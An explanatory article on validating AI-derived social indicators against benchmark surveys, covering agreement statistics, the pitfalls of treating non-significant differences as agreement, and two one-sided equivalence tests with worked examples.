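# Equivalence testing of AI-derived social indicators against an authoritative benchmark

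## What is compared when an AI-derived indicator is checked against a benchmark

An AI-derived indicator is a number that an AI model produces from images, text or other raw data to describe a place, a group or a text. For example, a model might rate poverty in every neighbourhood of a city from street photographs. A census survey of the same neighbourhoods serves as the benchmark because researchers already trust its poverty rates. Suppose the city closed job centres in some neighbourhoods years ago, and a researcher wants to know whether poverty is higher there today. The researcher can run the analysis on the survey or on the photograph ratings. Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that the two results differ by no more than a margin the researcher chose before seeing the data.

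Models now produce such indicators for many subjects. *Urban visual intelligence* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2023) ran image-labelling software over 27 million street images and estimated poverty, crime, health and travel habits from the shares of trees, façades and cars in view. *CityLens* (Liu, Pang et al., 2025) tested 17 general-purpose models in 17 cities on 11 indicators, including GDP, house prices, violent crime and life expectancy. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie et al., 2026) mapped household wealth across Africa from satellite images. Indicators can also describe individual people. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (Jiang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had a language model estimate how much each of about 6,900 Chinese workers used a computer or managed others, given the rest of that worker's survey record. The opening case resembles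 a real study in Phoenix, *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (Howell, Wu et al., 2025), which had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate street images and used a census survey as the benchmark for poverty.

### Effects and their uncertainty

The survey and the photograph ratings are two measurement approaches, or ways of measuring the same outcome. The made-up figures below give poverty rates under both approaches for a city of eight neighbourhoods.

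| Neighbourhood | Job centre | Benchmark poverty (%) | AI-derived poverty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | 14 | 12 |
| B | closed | 22 | 20 |
| C | closed | 30 | 28 |
| D | closed | 38 | 36 |
| E | open | 6 | 8 |
| F | open | 14 | 16 |
| G | open | 22 | 24 |
| H | open | 30 | 32 |

In the survey, poverty averages 26 per cent where the job centre closed and 18 per cent elsewhere. This difference of 8 percentage points is the effect, written δ, which is the estimated relation between an explanatory variable (here, closure) and the outcome under one measurement approach. The photograph ratings average 24 and 20 per cent, so their δ is 4 points. "Effect" here includes mere associations, and the table does not prove that the closures caused any poverty. In real studies, researchers usually estimate δ with a regression, which fits the outcome as a weighted sum of several variables and so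 allows for other differences between neighbourhoods.

Eight neighbourhoods are too few to support a conclusion. In a larger city, the survey might again give an effect of 8 points, now with a standard error of 3. This means that if the researcher could draw the sample afresh many times, the estimates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from 2.1 to 13.9 points. If researchers repeatedly compute such intervals from valid models, 95 per cent of the intervals will contain the true effect, though this rate describes the procedure and not any single interval.

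A p-value always refers to a hypothesis about the size of the effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis and every other assumption in the model were correct. Under the hypothesis of no effect, the estimate of 8 is 2.67 standard errors away and p is about 0.008. By convention, researchers call a result with p below 0.05 statistically significant. They can also test other effect sizes, such as 4 points, which is 1.33 standard errors from the estimate and gives a p of about 0.18. The 95 per cent interval contains every hypothesised effect with a p-value above 0.05, so it includes 4 and excludes 0. Many people misread a p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant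 results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

Surveys report poverty in percentage points, while a model may rate it from 0 to 10. To put both on one scale, researchers often convert each series to standardised units (SD) by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the table, the benchmark column has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so its effect of 8 points becomes 0.76 SD. The AI column has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so its effect of 4 points becomes 0.41 SD.

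### Agreement unit by unit

The most common check compares the two series neighbourhood by neighbourhood. The correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, r is 0.98. A related figure, R², is the share of the variation in the benchmark that a model's predictions account for.

A high correlation does not mean that the values agree. The classic demonstration is *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986), in which 17 people blew into two types of meter that record how fast air leaves the lungs. The correlation between the meters was 0.94, yet the two readings for one person could differ by as much as 80 litres per minute. Readings that fall on a straight line correlate perfectly, even if one instrument always reads twice as high as the other. Correlation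 also rises with the spread of the sample. It was 0.88 among people who blew less than 500 litres per minute, 0.90 among the rest and 0.94 overall, although the meters agreed no better in the full group.

Their alternative starts from the difference between the two measurements for each unit. If d̄ is the mean of these differences and s their standard deviation, the limits of agreement are

d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s.

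If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95 per cent of them fall between the limits. For the two meters, d̄ was −2.1 and s was 38.8, so the limits were about −80 and +76 litres per minute (rounding 1.96 to 2), which is too wide for clinical use. For two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, which Bland and Altman considered close enough. The eight neighbourhoods have a mean difference of 0 and limits of about −4.2 and +4.2 points. Whether an error of 4 points is tolerable depends on how the numbers will be used, and Bland and Altman advised researchers to decide this in advance. The method needs both series in the same units, so it cannot directly compare a rating from 0 to 10 with a percentage.

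Maps of wealth made from satellite images can have a high R² and still have large errors for individual neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues trained a model with an R² of 0.75, near the top of the range in published work. Its 90 per cent prediction intervals, which should contain a neighbourhood's true value nine times in ten, have a median width of 28.7 points on a wealth index that runs from 0 to 100. When they used the model's best estimates to classify neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20, they misclassified 20 per cent of those below the line and 13 per cent of those above it.

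Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark. As Bland and Altman noted, even a perfect new method will fail to agree with an old one that gives variable readings. The American Community Survey, the poverty benchmark in Phoenix, questions only a sample of households, and for areas with fewer than 65,000 people the Census Bureau (2020) pools five years of answers. The Bureau publishes a 90 per cent margin of error with each estimate. If a neighbourhood has an estimated poverty rate of 20 per cent and a margin of 8 points, its 90 per cent interval runs from 12 to 28 per cent, and its standard error is 8 divided by 1.645, or about 4.9 points. An AI estimate of 25 per cent could be closer to the truth than the survey's 20 per cent.

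A model can give consistent results across repeated runs without agreeing with a benchmark. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 contributors to a European Commission consultation on AI who had both written a text and answered survey questions. A language model scored the texts five times for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Agreement coefficients between the runs were above 0.99, but the correlations between the scores and the same contributors' survey answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. One reason is that the prompt captured how prominently a text voiced a concern, whereas the survey measured how strong the concern was.

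### Agreement on averages and levels

Two series can have the same mean and differ in every unit. The city-wide mean in the table is 22 per cent under both approaches, although no neighbourhood has the same value in both columns. Conversely, a model that adds 10 points to every benchmark value overstates poverty everywhere, but its correlation with the benchmark is 1 and the estimated effect of closure is still 8 points, because the extra 10 points cancel when the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Such a series would badly mislead an official counting the neighbourhoods above a poverty threshold, but not the researcher with the job-centre question.

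Compression is harder to notice. Liu and colleagues found that their models' predictions often collapsed towards the city-wide average. Their scores are for 2025 models, but the pattern is worth checking for in any series. Suppose a model returns 11 plus half the benchmark value. The mean remains 22 and the correlation is 1, but the effect falls from 8 points to 4. In standardised units, both approaches give an effect of 0.76 SD, because the standard deviation halves too. A study that standardises its outcomes, as Howell and colleagues did in Phoenix, therefore cannot detect compression of this kind. Correlation does not reveal it either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.94 even though one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones. The pattern is easy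 to see in a Bland–Altman plot, which plots the differences against the averages, but hard to see in an ordinary scatterplot.

Averages can also be wrong for some groups and not for others. In the consultation data, business associations voiced more concern in their public texts than in their survey answers, while for public authorities the gap was smaller or reversed. Comparing the two kinds of organisation would therefore give different results in the texts and in the survey.

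### Agreement on the effect

For a researcher who plans to use the indicator in a regression, the quantity that matters is θ, the effect under the AI approach minus the effect under the benchmark. In the table, θ is 4 − 8 = −4 points, or about −0.36 SD. The photograph ratings halve the effect even though they correlate with the survey at 0.98, are never more than 2 points off, and reproduce the city's average exactly.

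This happens because the model's small errors vary with the explanatory variable, a pattern statisticians call differential error. The model underestimates poverty by 2 points in every neighbourhood that lost its job centre and overestimates it by 2 points in all the others. Benchmark poverty ranges from 6 to 38 per cent, so errors of this size barely lower the correlation, but they halve the gap between the two groups, from 8 points to 4.

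The same errors do no harm when they are arranged differently. If the model overrates the poorest and the least poor neighbourhood in each group by 2 points and underrates the two in between by 2, the correlation is again 0.98 and the average and the limits of agreement are unchanged, but the estimated effect is now exactly 8 points. Statistics that only pair up the units cannot distinguish the harmless arrangement from the harmful one, because they do not take into account which neighbourhoods lost a job centre.

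Real data contain gaps of similar size. Jiang and colleagues compared AI scores of job characteristics with the survey items they were meant to stand in for, then related each to job satisfaction, with the AI measure as the explanatory variable rather than the outcome. Across occupations, the AI scores for computer use correlated with the survey item at 0.90. The association with job satisfaction was 0.126 SD with the survey item and 0.079 with the AI scores, which rose to 0.103 with a differently worded prompt. For weekly working hours, the better of the two prompts gave a correlation of 0.77 and an association of −0.145, against −0.240 with the survey item. The standard errors are around 0.03, so chance could explain part of any single gap, but the AI coefficients were mostly smaller in magnitude across 48 comparisons. No AI coefficient was significant with the opposite sign to the survey's.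 A reader relying on the AI scores would often have been wrong about the size of an association but rarely about its direction.

Better correlations do not reliably produce more accurate regression coefficients, either. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports exploratory checks on survey answers generated by language models. One correction to the generated data cut the error in regression coefficients by 53 per cent for one pairing of model and survey and raised it by 136 per cent for another. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *Measurement in the Age of AI* that every measure simplifies reality, and that what matters is whether it keeps the features the research question needs. They argue that cheap AI measurement makes this pressing because a researcher can now build many plausible measures of one concept, and these may yield different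 estimates.

### How researchers validate AI measures now

To examine how published research handles the problem, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, screened 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading social science journals. They found 27 papers, from five of the journals, in which researchers had prompted a language model to produce a number or category for a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of them and simulated survey participants in the other three. The resulting measurements usually fed into the paper's main analysis.

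For 39 tasks the researchers compared the model's output with a gold standard, in most cases human labels or survey answers. They usually reported percent agreement or a correlation. Percent agreement can overstate a model's performance because it does not correct for chance matches. For example, if 90 per cent of posts are inoffensive, a model that labels every post inoffensive agrees with the human coders 90 per cent of the time. Some gold standards were very small, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. Eight tasks, spread over six papers, had no reported validation, and some papers validated one of their AI measures but not the others.

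The review leaves out satellite and street-image work, where the usual check is R² against survey values. Medical researchers instead adopted Bland and Altman's limits of agreement, which 85 per cent of agreement studies used in the 2012 review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*. This check is stricter, but it would not have caught the halved effect in the job-centre example, because the limits are the same whether the effect is 4 points or 8.

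## Why a non-significant difference does not show agreement

In the job-centre example, using the photograph ratings halves the effect of closure, and θ measures the difference between the two effects. In a real study θ is an estimate with a standard error, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the difference is small enough to ignore. A non-significant result in an ordinary significance test does not show agreement, although many researchers treat it as if it did. A difference can miss significance because it is small or because the study is too imprecise to detect it, and the test does not distinguish between the two cases.

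### The test of no difference

The test starts from the null hypothesis that θ is exactly zero, so that the AI-derived indicator and the benchmark would give the same effect in an unlimited sample. The researcher divides the estimated difference by its standard error,

z = θ̂ / SE,

and rejects the null hypothesis if z lies beyond 1.96 in either direction, where p is below 0.05. Otherwise she does not reject it.

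Suppose the effect under the AI approach is 0.15 SD smaller than under the benchmark, with a standard error of 0.13. Then z is −1.15, p is 0.25, and the analyst does not reject the null hypothesis of no difference. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two approaches give the same effect. The test assumes no difference, and the result shows only that the data are consistent with that assumption. They are also consistent with many other differences, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for θ runs from −0.40 to 0.10 SD. In the job-centre example the benchmark effect was 0.76 SD, so a difference of −0.40 SD would mean that the AI series loses more than half of it. The Phoenix study inferred agreement between photograph ratings and a census survey from a non-significant difference.

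The mistake is much older than AI measurement. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the medical habit of calling a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered clinically worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22 per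 cent, but doctors were slow to appreciate this because most of the individual trials had found no significant effect.

Authors still treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a count of abstracts in three leading psychology journals, where authors concluded that an effect was absent for 72 per cent of the non-significant findings they mentioned.

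Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, recommends looking at the edges of the confidence interval instead. He imagines two studies of an outcome for which effects begin to matter at about 0.1. A standard regression table would mark both results as insignificant, but one interval, from −0.02 to 0.04, excludes every effect that matters, while the other, from −0.45 to 0.48, leaves large effects possible in both directions. An interval can also exclude important effects on one side only. In another of his examples, the threshold is 0.02 and the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.034, which rules out a meaningful harm but not a meaningful benefit. Similarly, a comparison with a benchmark could show that an AI series does not understate an effect by much, but leave open that it overstates the effect by a lot.

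### How often the test misses a real difference

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size really exists. For a true difference θ it is

power = Φ(θ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−θ/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last term covers significant results in the wrong direction and is usually negligible. Take a true difference of 0.30 SD, about 3 percentage points of poverty in the example city, and a standard error of 0.13. The true difference is 2.31 standard errors from zero, so the power is about Φ(0.35), or 64 per cent, and the test misses the difference 36 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 0.20 it misses the difference 68 per cent of the time.

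The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The table uses a made-up study in which 400 neighbourhoods give a standard error of 0.13.

| Neighbourhoods | Standard error (SD) | Estimates that pass as "no significant difference" | Chance of missing a true difference of 0.30 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,704 | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 | under 1% |
| 676 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 15% |
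| 400 | 0.13 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 36% |
| 169 | 0.20 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 68% |
| 75 | 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.59 | 83% |

A smaller study therefore passes more easily, as does a noisier one, because careless measurement or a badly chosen regression also raises the standard error. With 75 neighbourhoods, the effect from the AI approach could differ from the benchmark's by more than half a standard deviation without the difference being significant. Most researchers hope to find an effect, so a weak design works against them, but it helps a researcher who hopes to show that a cheap AI measure can replace a survey. Some of the gold standards that Desai and colleagues reviewed were so small that quite inaccurate measures could pass.

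A non-significant result is still some evidence of agreement, and the test's power determines how much. If there is no difference, the result is non-significant 95 per cent of the time. If the true difference is 0.30 SD and the standard error is 0.13, it is non-significant 36 per cent of the time, so a non-significant result is about 2.6 times as likely with no difference as with a difference of 0.30 SD. With a standard error of 0.20, the ratio falls to 1.4. In the trial of 100 patients it was about 1, because the result would have been non-significant 95 per cent of the time whether or not the treatments differed by the worthwhile amount.

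Very large samples create the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher compares two wealth measures over 40,000 squares of a satellite map and the standard error falls to 0.013. If the true difference in effects is 0.04 SD, the test rejects the null hypothesis 87 per cent of the time. On the example city's poverty scale, that difference is 0.4 percentage points, which few people would care about. Two measurement approaches almost never give exactly the same effect, so with enough data the test will find a significant difference for nearly every AI measure, including excellent ones.

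### Overlapping intervals and mismatched stars

Researchers who do not test θ directly often compare the two effects by eye. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) noted in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* that data analysts often conclude that two estimates do not differ if their confidence intervals overlap.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is less sensitive than the test of no difference. For two independent estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the 95 per cent intervals separate only when the estimates are more than 1.96(s₁ + s₂) apart. The difference becomes significant at 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²), which is always smaller. If both standard errors are 3 points, the difference is significant from 8.3 points, but the intervals do not separate until 11.8. Cumming's (2009) rule of thumb in *Inference by eye* is that p is about 0.01 when two intervals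 just touch, and reaches 0.05 when they overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval).

Cumming's rule holds for independent estimates only, and an AI series and its benchmark usually describe the same neighbourhoods. A sample that happens to contain unusually poor neighbourhoods among those with closed job centres will push both effects up together. If ρ is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is

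SE(θ̂) = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

Suppose the survey gives an effect of 8 points and the photograph ratings give 4, each with a standard error of 3. The 95% intervals run from 2.1 to 13.9 and from −1.9 to 9.9, so they mostly overlap. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 and p would be 0.35. If their correlation ρ is 0.9, the standard error is 1.3 and p is 0.003. The intervals don't change with the correlation, so a reader can't tell from them whether the difference is significant.

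A reader could make another mistake with the same pair of estimates. The survey effect of 8 points is significant (p = 0.008) and the photograph effect of 4 is not (p = 0.18), so the reader might conclude that the AI measure fails to pick up what the survey shows. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warned against such comparisons, even when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares one result with p = 0.2, which most people would dismiss, and another with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. Their z-values are 1.28 and 2.81. If the results come from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 has a standard error of √2, or 1.41, and is well short of significance.

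Two significant results do not show agreement either. In the data that Jiang and colleagues analysed, computer use was significantly associated with job satisfaction under both the survey item and the AI scores, but the AI-based estimate was more than a third smaller. Whether or not both results are significant, the researcher still has to estimate θ and its standard error.

### The power approach for generic drugs

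Drug researchers faced the problem of low power long before AI measures existed. A company that wants to sell a generic medicine must show that its product delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original does. For years the standard method was to test for a difference and then check the test's power. Researchers first fixed an equivalence margin, the largest difference in average blood levels that would still count as negligible. If the test did not reject the hypothesis of no difference, they estimated its power to detect a difference as large as the margin, and declared the products equivalent only if that power was at least 80 per cent.

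This "power approach" blocks the weakest studies, but Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that it is a poor test. He considered a small study with a margin of 20 units. If the estimated difference is 10 units, the power approach declares the products equivalent when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, even though the more precise study gives much better grounds for believing that the difference is below 20.

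Suppose an AI indicator counts as agreeing with its benchmark if the difference between them is not significant and the study has at least 80 per cent power to detect a difference as large as the margin. With a margin of 0.30 SD, that power requires a standard error of about 0.107 or less. A study with an estimated difference of 0.19 and a standard error of 0.10 passes, although its 95 per cent interval extends to 0.39, beyond the margin. A study with an estimate of 0.11 and a standard error of 0.05 fails because the difference is significant, although its whole interval, from 0.01 to 0.21, lies within the margin.

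Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach declares two products equivalent when they differ by exactly the margin. This error rate varies with the study, although many users believed it was 5 per cent, the level of the significance test, and others 20 per cent, the complement of the required power. Its maximum is 6 per cent with 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left after fitting the model), 10 per cent with 40 and 12 per cent with 100, and it approaches 20 per cent as the number grows. In very precise studies the rate is close to zero, but products that really are equivalent can also fail. When the margin was eight standard errors wide, two products that differed by only 60 per cent of the margin had almost no chance of passing.

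Schuirmann recommended two one-sided tests (TOST), in which the researcher must reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin before concluding equivalence. When he set both methods to the same maximum error rate, TOST was at least as likely as the power approach to identify equivalent products, whatever the study's precision.

### The mistake in leading economics journals

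Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, measured how often published claims of "no effect" survive an equivalence test. He selected 279 claims that some relationship was absent or negligible. They came from the abstracts of 158 articles that five top economics journals published from 2020 to 2023. One claim, from a study that assigned economics students to tutorial groups by ability, was "High-ability students are unaffected". More than 72 per cent carried no qualification about statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. He then kept the 876 estimates that he could recompute from public data and convert to a common scale. They supported 135 claims in 81 articles, and over 90 per cent of the estimates were non-significant in the ordinary test.

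Fitzgerald ran TOST on each estimate with two margins, ±0.2 SD of the outcome and a partial correlation of ±0.1. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables move together after allowing for the others in the regression. Both margins are conventional benchmarks for a "small" effect. He considered them lenient for economics, where more than a quarter of published estimates are smaller than a partial correlation of 0.1, so an article in a top journal that claims no effect should pass easily.

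Many estimates failed Fitzgerald's equivalence tests. The failure rate was between 36 and 39 per cent at a margin of ±0.2 SD and between 61 and 63 per cent at ±0.1 SD, depending on how he averaged across claims and articles. The latest version of *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* describes these figures as the share of estimates that fail for the average null claim. Without averaging by claim, over 39 per cent of the estimates fail at ±0.2 SD and over 69 per cent at ±0.1 SD, according to Fitzgerald's 2025 slides.

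Other economists expected high failure rates. Fitzgerald surveyed 62 researchers in the spring of 2024 through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where academics forecast the results of studies. The median respondent would have accepted a failure rate of about 11 per cent at the ±0.2 margin and 13 per cent at the ±0.1 partial-correlation margin, but predicted 35 and 38 per cent. The 35 per cent prediction was almost exactly right, but the 38 per cent prediction was far too low. To bring the failure rate at the partial-correlation margin down to 13 per cent, Fitzgerald would have had to widen the margin from 0.1 to 0.317, which is larger than nearly three quarters of published effects in economics.

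Low precision contributed more to the failures than large estimates did. The median estimate had 83 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to satisfy the power approach, but about a third had less than 50 per cent. Precision also explains much of the gap between the two margins. The standard error of a partial correlation near zero is about 1 divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, and TOST requires an estimate to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each edge of the margin. With fewer than about 270 degrees of freedom, even an estimate of zero fails at ±0.1. The median estimate has 180, largely because many of the studies group their observations into few clusters, so more than half of the estimates could not have passed at that margin, whatever their value. Estimates that fail still do not support a claim of no effect, but failing does not show that the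 claim is false, so the 63 per cent should not be read as the share of such claims that are false.

The main weakness of the reanalysis is that it applies the same two margins to every topic, from school attendance to house prices. Fitzgerald accepts that such benchmarks can be useful for judging a whole literature but are rarely suitable for a single research question. Koobs and Koning, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, object to equivalence testing more generally, because they doubt that researchers should use a test at one margin to decide whether an effect is negligible. Fitzgerald partly addresses this concern by plotting the failure rate over a range of margins, so readers can look up the margin they find reasonable. At ±0.6 SD, three times the conventional benchmark, the failure rate is still above 10 per cent.

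## How the equivalence test works

An equivalence test swaps the hypotheses of the ordinary significance test. The researcher starts by assuming that the AI-derived indicator and the benchmark give materially different effects, and concludes that they agree only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. A small or noisy study will usually fail to show agreement because it cannot rule out a material difference. In an ordinary test, the same study would usually find no significant difference, which could be mistaken for agreement.

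The null hypothesis is that the difference in effects is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and the alternative is that it is smaller:

H₀: θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ

H₁: −Δ < θ < Δ

Researchers can estimate θ and its standard error with a stacked regression, which fits both series at once. They have to choose the margin, Δ, before they see the data.

### Two one-sided tests

The null hypothesis covers two ranges, one below −Δ and one above Δ, and TOST tests each range separately. The test statistics are

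z_lower = (θ̂ + Δ) / SE

z_upper = (θ̂ − Δ) / SE.

The lower test rejects θ ≤ −Δ if z_lower is above 1.645, and the upper test rejects θ ≥ Δ if z_upper is below −1.645. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5 per cent of the time. The researcher concludes equivalence only if both tests reject. Researchers report the larger of the two p-values as the p-value of the whole procedure, because both are below 0.05 exactly when the larger one is.

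Suppose the effect under the AI approach is 0.05 SD larger than under the benchmark, and the margin is 0.15 SD. The table shows the result for two different standard errors.

| | SE = 0.04 | SE = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| z_lower | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| z_upper | −2.50 | −1.25 |
| p-value of the equivalence test | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| p-value of the test of no difference | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 90% confidence interval for θ | −0.02 to 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.18 |

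The test of no difference is non-significant in both studies, and its p-value is higher in the noisier one. Only the study with the standard error of 0.04 passes the equivalence test. In the other, a true difference of 0.15 would produce an estimate of 0.05 or lower about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out a difference that large.

Together, the two conditions mean that the study passes if the estimate is closer to zero than Δ − 1.645 SE. With a margin of 0.15, estimates within 0.084 of zero pass when the standard error is 0.04, and estimates within 0.018 of zero pass when it is 0.08. If the standard error is above 0.091, even an estimate of zero fails.

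TOST needs no correction for running two tests, although multiple tests usually call for a stricter threshold because each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. Suppose θ is really 0.20. The hypothesis θ ≥ 0.15 is then true, and the upper test wrongly rejects it in at most 5 per cent of samples. The researcher concludes equivalence only if both tests reject, so her error rate cannot exceed 5 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of procedure an intersection–union test, and *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) analyses the drug tests in these terms.

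In small samples the standard error is uncertain, so researchers replace 1.645 with a larger value from the t distribution. *Intraoperative measurement of the ascending aortic diameter* compares a surgical measurement with a CT scan in six patients, for which the value is 2.015. The surgeons' readings averaged 0.53 mm lower than the CT readings. With so few patients, the researchers did not treat a non-significant t-test as evidence of agreement, and instead set a margin of 2 mm. The 90 per cent interval ran from −1.14 to 0.08 mm, within the margin, so the measurement passed the test (p = 0.0024). Six patients were enough because the differences varied little between patients.

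### Why the interval is 90 per cent

The upper test rejects when θ̂ + 1.645 SE is below Δ, and the lower test rejects when θ̂ − 1.645 SE is above −Δ. These two quantities are the ends of the 90 per cent confidence interval, so a study passes at the 5 per cent level exactly when that interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

Checking whether a 90 per cent interval lies inside the margins tests equivalence at the 5 per cent level, because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent error in one tail and the matching interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end. The more usual 95 per cent interval leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end, so using it means running TOST at the 2.5 per cent level. With an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.055, the upper limit is 0.14 for the 90 per cent interval and 0.16 for the 95 per cent interval, so at a margin of 0.15 the study passes only with the 90 per cent interval.

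Berger and Hsu warned that the match between a 5 per cent test and a 90 per cent interval does not hold in general. It holds for TOST because the interval misses the true value equally often on each side. If an interval were too low 9 per cent of the time and too high 1 per cent of the time, it would still cover the true value 90 per cent of the time, but a test based on it could have an error rate of 9 per cent. Researchers who compute intervals by resampling skewed data should check for this imbalance. A 95 per cent interval can also lead to the same conclusion as TOST if it is built by stretching the 90 per cent interval to include zero when it does not already. If θ is positive, the stretched interval can miss it only by ending too low, which happens 5 per cent of the time, and the reverse holds if θ is negative.

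### Four possible results

A researcher can run the test of no difference alongside the equivalence test, and together they have four possible outcomes. The examples all use a margin of 0.15 SD.

| Result | Test of no difference | Equivalence test | Example: estimate (SE) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | not significant | passes | 0.05 (0.04) | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Different but negligible | significant | passes | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.02 to 0.08 |
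| Different | significant | fails | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Inconclusive | not significant | fails | 0.05 (0.08) | −0.08 to 0.18 |

The same estimate can give a different result with a larger sample. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a hypothetical fatigue experiment in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes did not also change people's moods. The two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the researchers consider any difference under 0.5 too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive because the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The difference is now significant (p = 0.003), and the equivalence test narrowly passes (p = 0.048). This result belongs in the "different but negligible" row, as would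 a large satellite study with a tiny but significant difference in effects.

A result in the "different" row shows that θ is not zero, but θ may still lie within the margin, as the interval from 0.10 to 0.30 shows. Claiming that the AI series departs from the benchmark by more than the margin requires a minimum-effect test, in which the interval must lie wholly above Δ or wholly below −Δ. If the equivalence and minimum-effect tests share the same limits, they cannot both reject, but in this example neither does, because the interval contains Δ. Kim and Robinson (2019) therefore overstate the relationship in *Interval-Based Hypothesis Testing and Its Applications to Economics and Finance* when they write that one test always rejects and the other does not.

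A pass also doesn't rule out small differences. The chapter advises against writing that there is "no effect" or that two groups gave "similar" data, and recommends always stating the margin. For the first row, a researcher could write that she rejected differences in effects of 0.15 SD or more. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recommends printing the 90 per cent interval next to the margin, so that readers who prefer a different margin can judge the result.

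### Planning a study that can pass

The power of an equivalence test is the probability that it passes for a given true difference. If the standard error is known, it is

power = Φ((Δ − θ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((Δ + θ)/SE − 1.645) − 1,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When the true difference is zero, the estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80 per cent of the time. A study passes if its estimate is within Δ − 1.645 SE of zero. For 80 per cent power, then, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. For 90 per cent power it must be 3.29. This is only slightly more demanding than an ordinary power calculation, since the test of no difference has 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 2.80 standard errors.

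The table gives the chance of passing at a margin of 0.15 SD for larger versions of the made-up study from the previous section, in which 400 neighbourhoods gave a standard error of 0.13.

| Neighbourhoods | Standard error (SD) | True difference 0 | True difference 0.05 | True difference 0.10 | True difference 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,900 | 0.02 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% | 5% |
| 4,225 | 0.04 | 96% | 80% | 35% | 5% |
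| 2,704 | 0.05 | 82% | 63% | 26% | 5% |
| 1,056 | 0.08 | 18% | 15% | 8% | 3% |

The last column gives the rate of false passes when the true difference equals the margin, and it never exceeds 5 per cent. The other columns show that a narrow margin requires many more neighbourhoods. With a margin of 0.15, it takes about 2,570 neighbourhoods to reach 80 per cent power if the true difference is zero, and about 4,200 if it is 0.05. Halving the margin to 0.075 would quadruple the first figure, to about 10,300. It would raise the second about sixteenfold, to roughly 67,000, because a true difference of 0.05 would be only 0.025 from the margin instead of 0.10. A true difference of zero is an optimistic assumption for an AI measure. A city may not have thousands of neighbourhoods, but a high correlation between the two estimated effects also lowers the standard error of the difference.

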